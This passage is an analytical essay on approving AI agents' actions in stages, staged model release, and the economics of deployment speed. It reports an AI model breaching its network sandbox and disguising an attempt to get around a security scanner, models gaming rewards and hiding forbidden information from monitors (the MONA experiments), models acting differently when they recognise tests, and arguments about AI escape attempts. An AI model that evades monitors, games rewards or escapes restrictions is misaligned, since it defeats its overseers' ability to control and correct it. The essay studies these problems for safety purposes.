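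If she approves each command as it comes, she has more recent information but sees less of the plan. Suppose the disk fills up during the copying. The agent asks to delete some old log files, then last month's backups, then last week's. Each deletion makes room for work she has already approved. Forty commands later, the agent asks to delete the old database. She could have reversed that deletion while the backups existed, and now she can't. The command looks the same either way, so to see the danger she would have to remember that she approved deleting the backups.

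Under staged approval, she studies the whole plan first and changes it. The agent must switch the old database off for a full quarter before deleting it, and it gets no permission to delete anything until the last gate.

| Gate | What the manager can know | What she still can't know | Cost of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | The order of the steps, and which of them nobody can undo | Whether the copy will be accurate | Almost nothing |
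| After the copying | Whether all 200,000 records match | How the website will run on the new database | The price of an unused copy |
| After a week with the website on the new database | Whether customers can log in and order | Whether anything else needs the old database | A day's work to move the week's orders back |
| After a quarter with the old database switched off | Whether any quarterly program has failed | Whether a yearly one will | Rent for the old database |

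Switching off the old database tests what would break if it were deleted. The refund program stops, somebody in finance complains, and the company can turn the database back on in minutes. Keeping the old database running for a quarter would not have revealed the problem, because the program would have gone on reading out-of-date records without an error. The request to delete the backups isn't in the plan, so under this arrangement the manager has to treat it as a change to the plan.

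Nobody checks the agent's work between approval gates, so staged approval relies on limits that hold without supervision, such as denying the agent permission to delete anything.

### How people approve in practice

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, while its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that share were harmless.

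In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, each tester received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it appeared after fifty or more other requests.

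This is a problem for anyone who approves a migration command by command, because the deletion comes near the sixtieth request. Suppose that one migration in ten would delete data the company still needs, at a cost of £500,000. An approval step that always prevented this would save an average of £50,000 per migration. A reviewer who catches 17 per cent of such mistakes saves £8,500, and one who catches 5 per cent saves £2,500. The true figures could be higher, since a manager has more at stake in her own database than a paid tester in an invented one. They could also be lower, because the testers saw a plainly dangerous command, while the deletion looks like a routine last step.

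People seem to examine whole plans more closely than single requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single requests. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since people also reject plans because they want the work done differently.

A February 2026 Anthropic report on millions of interactions examined how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions this rose to over 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development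 but barely exist anywhere else* describes the difference as small. These users have partly switched from approving actions beforehand to intervening afterwards. This is sensible for edits they can reverse, but interrupting the agent is too late if it has already deleted a database.

Many users also approve some commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

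Anthropic responded by giving most approvals to a second AI system, a classifier, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at somebody else's systems. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have reduced the number of dangerous commands allowed only from 116 to 110.

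Anthropic sells the product and was about to make this mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company's evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

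The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A plan reviewed in advance might help, because it records what the user has agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, such as customer databases. Its incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations on a live database.

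### Judging a sequence of actions

Even a careful check of every action can miss their combined effect, because a harmful aim can be divided into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems of this kind with a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

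In one internal test at OpenAI, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at the barrier that kept them off the internet. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier, found one, and posted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

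In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised it and tried again. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. Anyone who read those comments alongside the actions could have understood this, but the scanner checked only for a forbidden item.

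OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. After a pause, the user looks at what happened and decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI restored limited access after testing these changes.

The monitor pauses for approval only when something looks wrong, which should preserve the user's attention better than requesting approval for every command. But if it raises too many false alarms, users may come to dismiss them as routinely as they approve commands. OpenAI says that its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

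The published evidence for the monitor is encouraging but thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no rates. One of the misses it rated low-severity was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, though the command timed out before it ran. Good results on known incidents also don't show how the monitor handles new ones. When OpenAI published the account, it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access.

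### Training on approval instead of results

A monitor can also fail if developers use its alarms to train the agent. An agent rewarded for good results and penalised for alarms may learn to avoid the alarms without giving up the behaviour they were meant to catch. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes a different training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA.

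In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions, and training makes those that lead to high reward more likely. An action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so training can discover a first step that is useful only because of what it makes possible at the tenth. MONA removes this credit. At each step, training favours the action a in situation s that has the highest value of

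rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

Suppose developers train an agent on database migrations. The agent first writes checks to compare the copy with the original, then makes the copy. It earns one score for the checks and another for how well the copy passes them.

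| Checks | Overseer's score for the checks | Later score for passing them | Total under ordinary training | First step's score under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

In ordinary training, the agent learns to write lax checks because they make the second step easy. With MONA, it learns to write thorough ones because the overseer scores them higher, which the overseer can do without detecting the trick. If both kinds scored 0.8, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either.

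Farquhar and colleagues call the lax checks a multi-step reward hack, an unwanted strategy that earns a high score only through two or more steps combined. They tested MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both kinds of training.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer scored the test cases on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases. It earned high scores, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower during training but did better on the held-back tests. This pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

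In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's decisions didn't change, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

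In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score. This rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hinted at nationality instead of stating it. The model's existing tendency to avoid mentioning nationality had apparently shaped what it learned, so the experiment is better evidence that training can produce hidden signals than that monitors cause them.

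The third environment was a small grid in which a simple program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original project's released data for one version of this game. With ordinary training, the program cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time.

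#### What MONA gives up

MONA prevents an agent from learning strategies that people can't follow, whether harmful or excellent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have scored that move badly, so Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to learn it. They intend the method for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for today's systems, whose misbehaviour they think developers can still usually detect and correct.

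MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. Each step must therefore be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own. MONA also only removes a reason to learn multi-step cheating, so a model that learned such a strategy some other way might still use it.

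The approval must not depend on the outcome. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The cheating returned because the agent soon learned to steer that copy by hinting at nationality again.

MONA's restriction doesn't rule out looking at results before going on, which the case for trials depends on. The restriction applies to the signal that shapes the agent, and the manager in the database example uses results only to decide whether the migration continues. If developers also trained the agent to pass her gates, using the final outcome as the reward, it might learn to produce results that look good on the day she checks.

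Overseers with perfect foresight don't exist outside a toy grid, so Heath replaced them with a simple program that had learned to predict which moves led to good or bad behaviour. In his best run, the agent showed no cheating but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. He is rightly cautious about calling this safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most versions only once. It remains unclear whether an imperfect overseer can train an agent that is both safe and useful.

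### When the system recognises the trial

A more basic problem is that a system may behave well because it recognises a trial, or because the stakes are still low, which pushes the detection probability d towards zero. Suppose a trial would reveal half of all flaws in a system that couldn't tell it from ordinary use. If the system recognises nine trials in ten and behaves well in those, d drops from 0.5 to 0.05, below the one in twelve needed to make the hospital trial worth running.

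Models can often recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several of them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as the likelier one about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. Both models and people did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats. In the same year, Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated tester, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test.

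The two figures measure different things, and neither measures d. A direct question suggests to the model that it may be in a test, so the first figure may overstate how often models notice one unprompted. The second leaves out models that notice but don't say so. Both figures also come from models more than a year old, and newer ones may well recognise tests more often. Most importantly, a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. To estimate the effect on d, researchers need to compare a model's behaviour in the same task with and without the clues.

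*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that depends on oversight, even when the reward doesn't favour it. In the experiments, following the rules always earned the most reward. But if every training episode looked supervised, a model that followed the rules only when it seemed to be supervised earned as much as one that always followed them, so the reward couldn't correct the difference. The training runs lasted only 20 steps and used artificial tasks. The results show that this can happen but don't establish how often it does in commercial models.

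Testers can make trials harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed situations from its own staff's use. Staged approval goes further, because the early stages, such as moving the example company's website to the new database, are real work, and the agent has no pretence to detect. But low stakes are harder to disguise. If the manager withholds permission to delete, the agent can find that out, and its good behaviour until it gets the permission is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

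### The attempt nobody can rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss an extreme case of this problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a review of the book, summarises their view that anyone who builds superintelligence with current or foreseeable methods will cause human extinction, and that governments should therefore halt large-scale AI development worldwide.

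Part of their case, which Yudkowsky (2026) sets out separately in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, is that people can't rehearse the first attempt at which failure would be fatal. He argues that people can experiment safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so any method for controlling stronger systems must rest on evidence from weaker ones. The two situations are bound to differ, because one is safe and the other isn't, and a system that reasons well may know which one it is in. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to see whether you can trust them with a billion.

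His examples come from engineering and war. The Mars Observer spacecraft, which cost $813 million, lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably leaked through a valve and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had fully reproduced. Engineers could correct mistakes on Viking 1, a Mars lander, by sending it new software by radio. But in 1982 an update meant to help its battery accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, and nobody could send a correction. An approval gate has the same weakness if a flaw in the plan can disable the means of stopping the plan.

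Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems teach people something, but he says people won't have learned enough from them. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft and still lost this one.

Several researchers had argued, in response to his earlier writing, that people can learn from experience. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training models on human feedback, expects people to learn much about controlling AI through ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks thinks systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to respond. Joe Carlsmith points out that people can learn from failures that aren't fatal, and might catch a system trying to seize power. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the first two parts of the book the best explanation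 of the basic risk for general readers, but thought the book ignored critical counterarguments.

Others who replied to Yudkowsky's article question whether having only one attempt makes the problem especially hard. Both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them usually wins. An AI system that tried to take over would also get only one try. Some failures, such as a system that only games its reward, might never threaten everyone, so the danger depends largely on how likely a failed attempt is to produce a system that seeks power.

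Gradual progress in an AI system's abilities doesn't guarantee gradual evidence about how it will behave. Suppose a system would gain 10 units of value by escaping human control and lose 90 if people caught it. Trying to escape is worthwhile for the system only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. That chance may rise steadily from 20 to 40 to 60 to 80 per cent over successive versions, and every one of them will behave perfectly. The next version, with a 95 per cent chance, will try to escape.

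Suppose that systems misjudge their chances of escaping, and 5 per cent of them try when their real chance of success is 60 per cent. Among 100 systems that misjudge independently, the probability that at least one will try is 99.4 per cent. Many such attempts would fail and so warn people, which is roughly what Marks expects. If the 100 systems are copies of one model, however, they may all misjudge in the same way or all judge correctly, which makes a warning much less certain.

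Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that the decisive flaws stay hidden until failure is fatal. Engineers often succeed under conditions they have never fully tested, so showing that conditions will change isn't enough. They would also need to show that no other method can find such flaws. For example, interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, might reveal a hidden aim before the model acts on it.

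Besides continuous growth, their critics would need to show that warning signs will appear while people can still stop, leave enough time for a remedy, and lead to remedies that keep working in stronger systems. Researchers could test the last condition now by developing a safeguard on one generation of models, predicting how often it will fail on the next, and comparing the prediction with the result. Accurate predictions over several generations would favour the critics, and repeated surprises would favour Yudkowsky, though these tests could not include a system capable of killing everyone.

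OpenAI's experience with its long-running model partly supports both sides. The company's existing tests missed the new behaviour, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the behaviour appeared during limited use, when the company could still pause access and correct some of the problems, as his critics would expect. The model also did not hide that it was getting around the scanner, so the episode provides little evidence about a system that waits to act until nobody can stop it.

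## Releasing AI models in stages

A company that has trained a new model has to decide who may use it and how soon. It can start with a few testers, then move on to paying customers, and perhaps later publish the weights. Each step may expose a flaw, but researchers may also find flaws over time as they study the models that people already use. Economists have begun to work out how fast a technology should spread when people can learn about its dangers in either way.

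### How the best pace depends on how people learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that many sectors of the economy can adopt and that may turn out to be dangerous. People learn about the danger over time, and some sectors that adopt the technology can't easily go back. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

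A simplified example shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, clear evidence of the danger has a 40 per cent chance of appearing each year, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Each year without such evidence makes danger less likely. A sector that adopts the technology gains if it is safe and loses if it is dangerous. Sectors' possible losses are spread evenly from zero to twenty times their gains, so those with the least to lose relative to their gains should adopt it first.

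| Years without bad news | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Highest ratio of loss to gain at which a sector should adopt | Share of sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.3 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 3.9 | 19% |
| 2 | 13% | 6.5 | 32% |
| 3 | 8% | 10.8 | 54% |
| 4 | 5% | 18.0 | 90% |

The example leaves out the value of waiting for still more evidence, which would slow adoption further.

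Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. In the hospital plan, if the software improved so fast that the later gain and the later loss both doubled, the group would still give up only 5 by waiting, but waiting would protect it from a loss of 400 instead of 200. The advantage of waiting over starting at once would rise from 55 to 115.

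In this model, firms left to themselves adopt AI too fast if they don't bear all the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the policy conclusion as tentative: slower deployment is probably better, and a machine learning tax combined with restrictions in particular sectors might work best.

This assumes that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If the yearly chance of evidence were instead proportional to the share of sectors using it, reaching 40 per cent only when all of them did, the 12 per cent that start would have less than a 5 per cent chance of exposing the danger in the first year. A year without evidence of danger would then be only a weak sign of safety, and the share of sectors that should adopt would barely change. It could make sense for more sectors to start early, because the others would learn from them.

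*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) places models by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles and by Gans in this learning-by-doing group. Guerreiro and his colleagues concluded in 2023 that neither requiring approval nor requiring tests is enough to get the best result. If tests are cheap, requiring them and making developers liable for harm comes close. A developer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to act on the results. Gans stresses that the case for delay depends heavily on how regulators learn about harms.

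### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a technology has a level, which may represent how widely a firm has deployed it or how far the firm has developed it. People learn more as the level rises and as time passes. The level can never go down. A regulator wants what is best for society, but the firm chooses the level and may know things that the regulator doesn't.

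The technology is either beneficial or harmful. If society's payoff is v, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g gets steeper as v rises. This covers a firm that bears only part of the harm or collects an outsized share of the gains. Such a firm is more willing to take risks than society is.

Suppose a developer can withhold a model, release it to 10 per cent of its potential users or release it to all of them. In each of two years, every percentage point of users brings a gain of 1 if the model is beneficial and a loss of 2 if it is harmful. The model has a 60 per cent chance of being beneficial. Releasing it to 10 per cent shows within a year whether it is beneficial or harmful, and nobody can take the model back from the people who have it.

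| Release in the first year | If the model is beneficial (0.6) | If it is harmful (0.4) | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | 200 | −400 | −40 |
| To 10 per cent, then to everyone unless it is harmful | 110 | −40 | 50 |
| To nobody, with nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that collects all the gains but bears only a quarter of the harm expects 80 from releasing the model to everyone and 62 from the slower course, so without a rule it chooses the full release.

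Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date t, the regulator asks what level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and knew only what she knows now. She makes that level the cap. The charge to the firm is then

0 if its level at date t is at or below the cap, and infinite if it is above.

In the example, the cap is 10 per cent in the first year. It then rises to 100 per cent if the news is good and stays at 10 per cent if it is bad. Because the release is irreversible, a cap can stop growth but can't reverse it.

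Their main theorem is that no rule in the class they consider, including taxes and mixtures of taxes and caps, gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. The worst case covers anything the firm might secretly know and however strongly it might favour risk. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the best she can do is choose every level herself, which is worth 50, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The rest of the proof must show that the speed limit always yields at least 50.

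A firm that knows more might stay below the cap. It gives harm less weight than society does, so if it thinks going further isn't worth the risk, society would agree. For example, a developer that secretly knew its model was harmful would lose 10 by releasing it to a tenth of users, so it would release it to nobody, and society's expected value would rise from 50 to 66. Much of the difficulty in the proof is showing that society would still agree when the firm goes slowly only to keep its own options open.

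A tax doesn't guarantee this, because the right tax depends on what the developer wants. Suppose the regulator charges 20 for an immediate release to everyone. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm would change its mind, but one that bears only a tenth would pay and go ahead.

| Rule | Society's result if the developer bears a quarter of the harm | If it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40 | −40 |
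| Tax of 20 on an immediate full release | 50 | −40 |
| Speed limit | 50 | 50 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's other theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to her rule. Other, more complicated rules also guarantee 50. For example, she could combine the cap with a subsidy of 12 for every developer that releases its model as widely as the cap allows. The developer that knew its model was harmful would then release it to a tenth of users, because 12 is more than the 10 it would lose. Society's expected value would be 50 instead of 66, so once the time came, the regulator would do better to cancel the subsidy.

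A rule is time-consistent if the regulator would never have a reason to replace it, whatever has happened so far. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee.

Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar conclusion about caps that tighten or loosen as the regulator learns. It uses this conclusion to justify regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on a limited scale under supervision.

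### What the speed limit takes for granted

The guarantee covers what the firm may know or want, but not the regulator's own mistakes about the technology. If she thinks the model has a 60 per cent chance of being beneficial and a well-informed outsider would say 20 per cent, she will set the wrong cap. The guarantee also doesn't solve Collingridge's problem of the missing item on the list.

She must also have a way to measure the level. For AI, this could mean the number of users, the computing power used in training, or the model's abilities, and these don't rise together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a cap on the number of customers wouldn't have stopped them. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their work leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

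If lawsuits or bad publicity made a firm more cautious than society would want, it might stop too early, and a cap can't make it speed up. Time-consistency also doesn't protect a rule against every pressure. The regulator in the model cares only about society's payoff, whereas the FDA had to deal with a company that fought for years to keep Makena on sale.

The model can also include a reason for waiting other than learning. Safety research or new laws may make a harmful technology safe, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit remains the best rule if this is harder once the technology is widespread. But the model has only one firm. A second developer, outside the regulator's reach, could release its own version to everybody while the first one waits.

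### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known early staged release of a language model was that of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released over nine months. The model could continue a passage of text with unusual fluency. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones later. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles generated by three of the larger versions.

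| Released in 2019 | Number of weights | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not rated |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and tried to build tools to recognise the model's writing. One team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full version's text, which the company thought too low to rely on. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full version.

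A smaller model can be a useful trial for a larger one. Credibility ratings rose by 0.65 between the second and third versions but by only 0.19 between the third and fourth, so the version released in August was a good guide to the one released in November. A trial like this would reveal much less about an ability that appears only in the largest version. The absence of misuse is also weaker evidence than it seems, because spammers had little reason to use the small versions.

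OpenAI could have stopped after any of the four releases but never did. By the end, stopping would have achieved little, because in August two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing.

### Three releases in 2026

Anthropic had a Mythos-class model ready in February 2026 but at first gave it only to a few partners, who used it to test and strengthen their defences against hacking. The public got access in June, when Anthropic considered its safeguards ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the four-month delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, says he thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

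The main benefit of this delay was probably that partners could repair weaknesses before criminals had an equally good tool. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this remedy to their model, so that waiting makes the technology itself less harmful. Information was probably a smaller benefit, because partners who want to defend their systems can find out what a model can do but reveal little about what criminals would do with it.

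OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said that ChatGPT subscribers would get it within days. A gap of a few days can reveal only flaws that show quickly, and even ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 took about three days to recognise. OpenAI's more important precaution was to restrict abilities instead of users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use those abilities.

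The French company Mistral released its Mistral Large 4 model in two stages. Customers could use it from 6 October through an interface that Mistral controlled, and anyone could download the weights from 29 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training between the two stages improved the model's results in programming and cyber defence. Mistral says it also used feedback from the preview.

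Mistral rightly held the preview before publishing the weights, the one step that nobody can undo. But when the preview opened, Mistral had already promised to publish them by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It could have broken that promise if something had gone badly wrong. Still, the three-week preview looks more like a period for improving the model than a point at which someone might have stopped the release.

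Mistral admits that the model could make real attacks easier. By Mistral's own measurements, the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests. That figure is for the model as published, but the licence lets people train it further, and anyone willing to ignore the licence can try to train the refusals away.

### Developers that stopped

OpenAI did use its option to stop with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's greater abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Stopping was relatively easy because there were no published copies to recall and no customers had come to depend on the model, as they had on GPT-4o.

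OpenAI also interrupted training. In August it announced a two-week pause in the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

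These interruptions show that developers can stop even expensive work, though most of them followed an incident. Learning from failure is useful, but it isn't the same as stopping at a planned gate because the evidence doesn't justify the next step.

In its latest delay, which is of a different kind, Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. The purpose was to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

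Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

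Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, outsiders never saw the original date in November and won't see the new one in January. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of its existing models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would be legally risky, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something.

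### A pledge withdrawn and a pause taken

In February 2026, nine months before it announced this delay, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Its safety policy originally committed it to hold models back until it had adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had also made an earlier promise, in 2023, to define its fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model needing the third level without fully defining the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic replied that its current policy did define the abilities that would require the fourth level, though not the detailed warning signs it had once promised.

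Koh and Sanguanmoo's idea of time-consistency helps explain why a company would drop its duty to pause and then pause anyway. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is easy to make when stopping is a distant prospect. When the moment comes, keeping the promise may mean losing the lead to a competitor the company trusts less, which gives it a reason to change the promise. The company avoids this conflict if it chooses to delay at a time when it can do so without losing the lead.

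That makes the November delay more believable but less useful as a safeguard. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough, and it can decide differently next year if it has lost its lead. An outside regulator would not lose customers by enforcing a pause, so it could keep a promise to pause that a company facing competition can't.

### What six weeks can buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer pause. The estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain.

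| Measure | Estimated delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Estimated delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the group's model, the six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. One reason it is so small is that research continues during the delay, so when the company starts training, it can use better methods than it had in November.

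However, these figures measure only lost time. If the employees Anthropic has moved find a way to prevent theft of the weights, the benefit could be large even though progress has hardly slowed. The same work might achieve much of this benefit without any delay, and no published evidence separates the effect of the work from that of the delay.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the effort is far too small. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he accused Amodei of wanting to slow from 90 to about 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course was to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total.

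### Learning from use

OpenAI has long defended a different approach, which it calls iterative deployment. It argued in 2023 that society adapts better to a series of gradual improvements than to one large jump, and that no laboratory can foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The company therefore releases models, watches what happens and corrects them.

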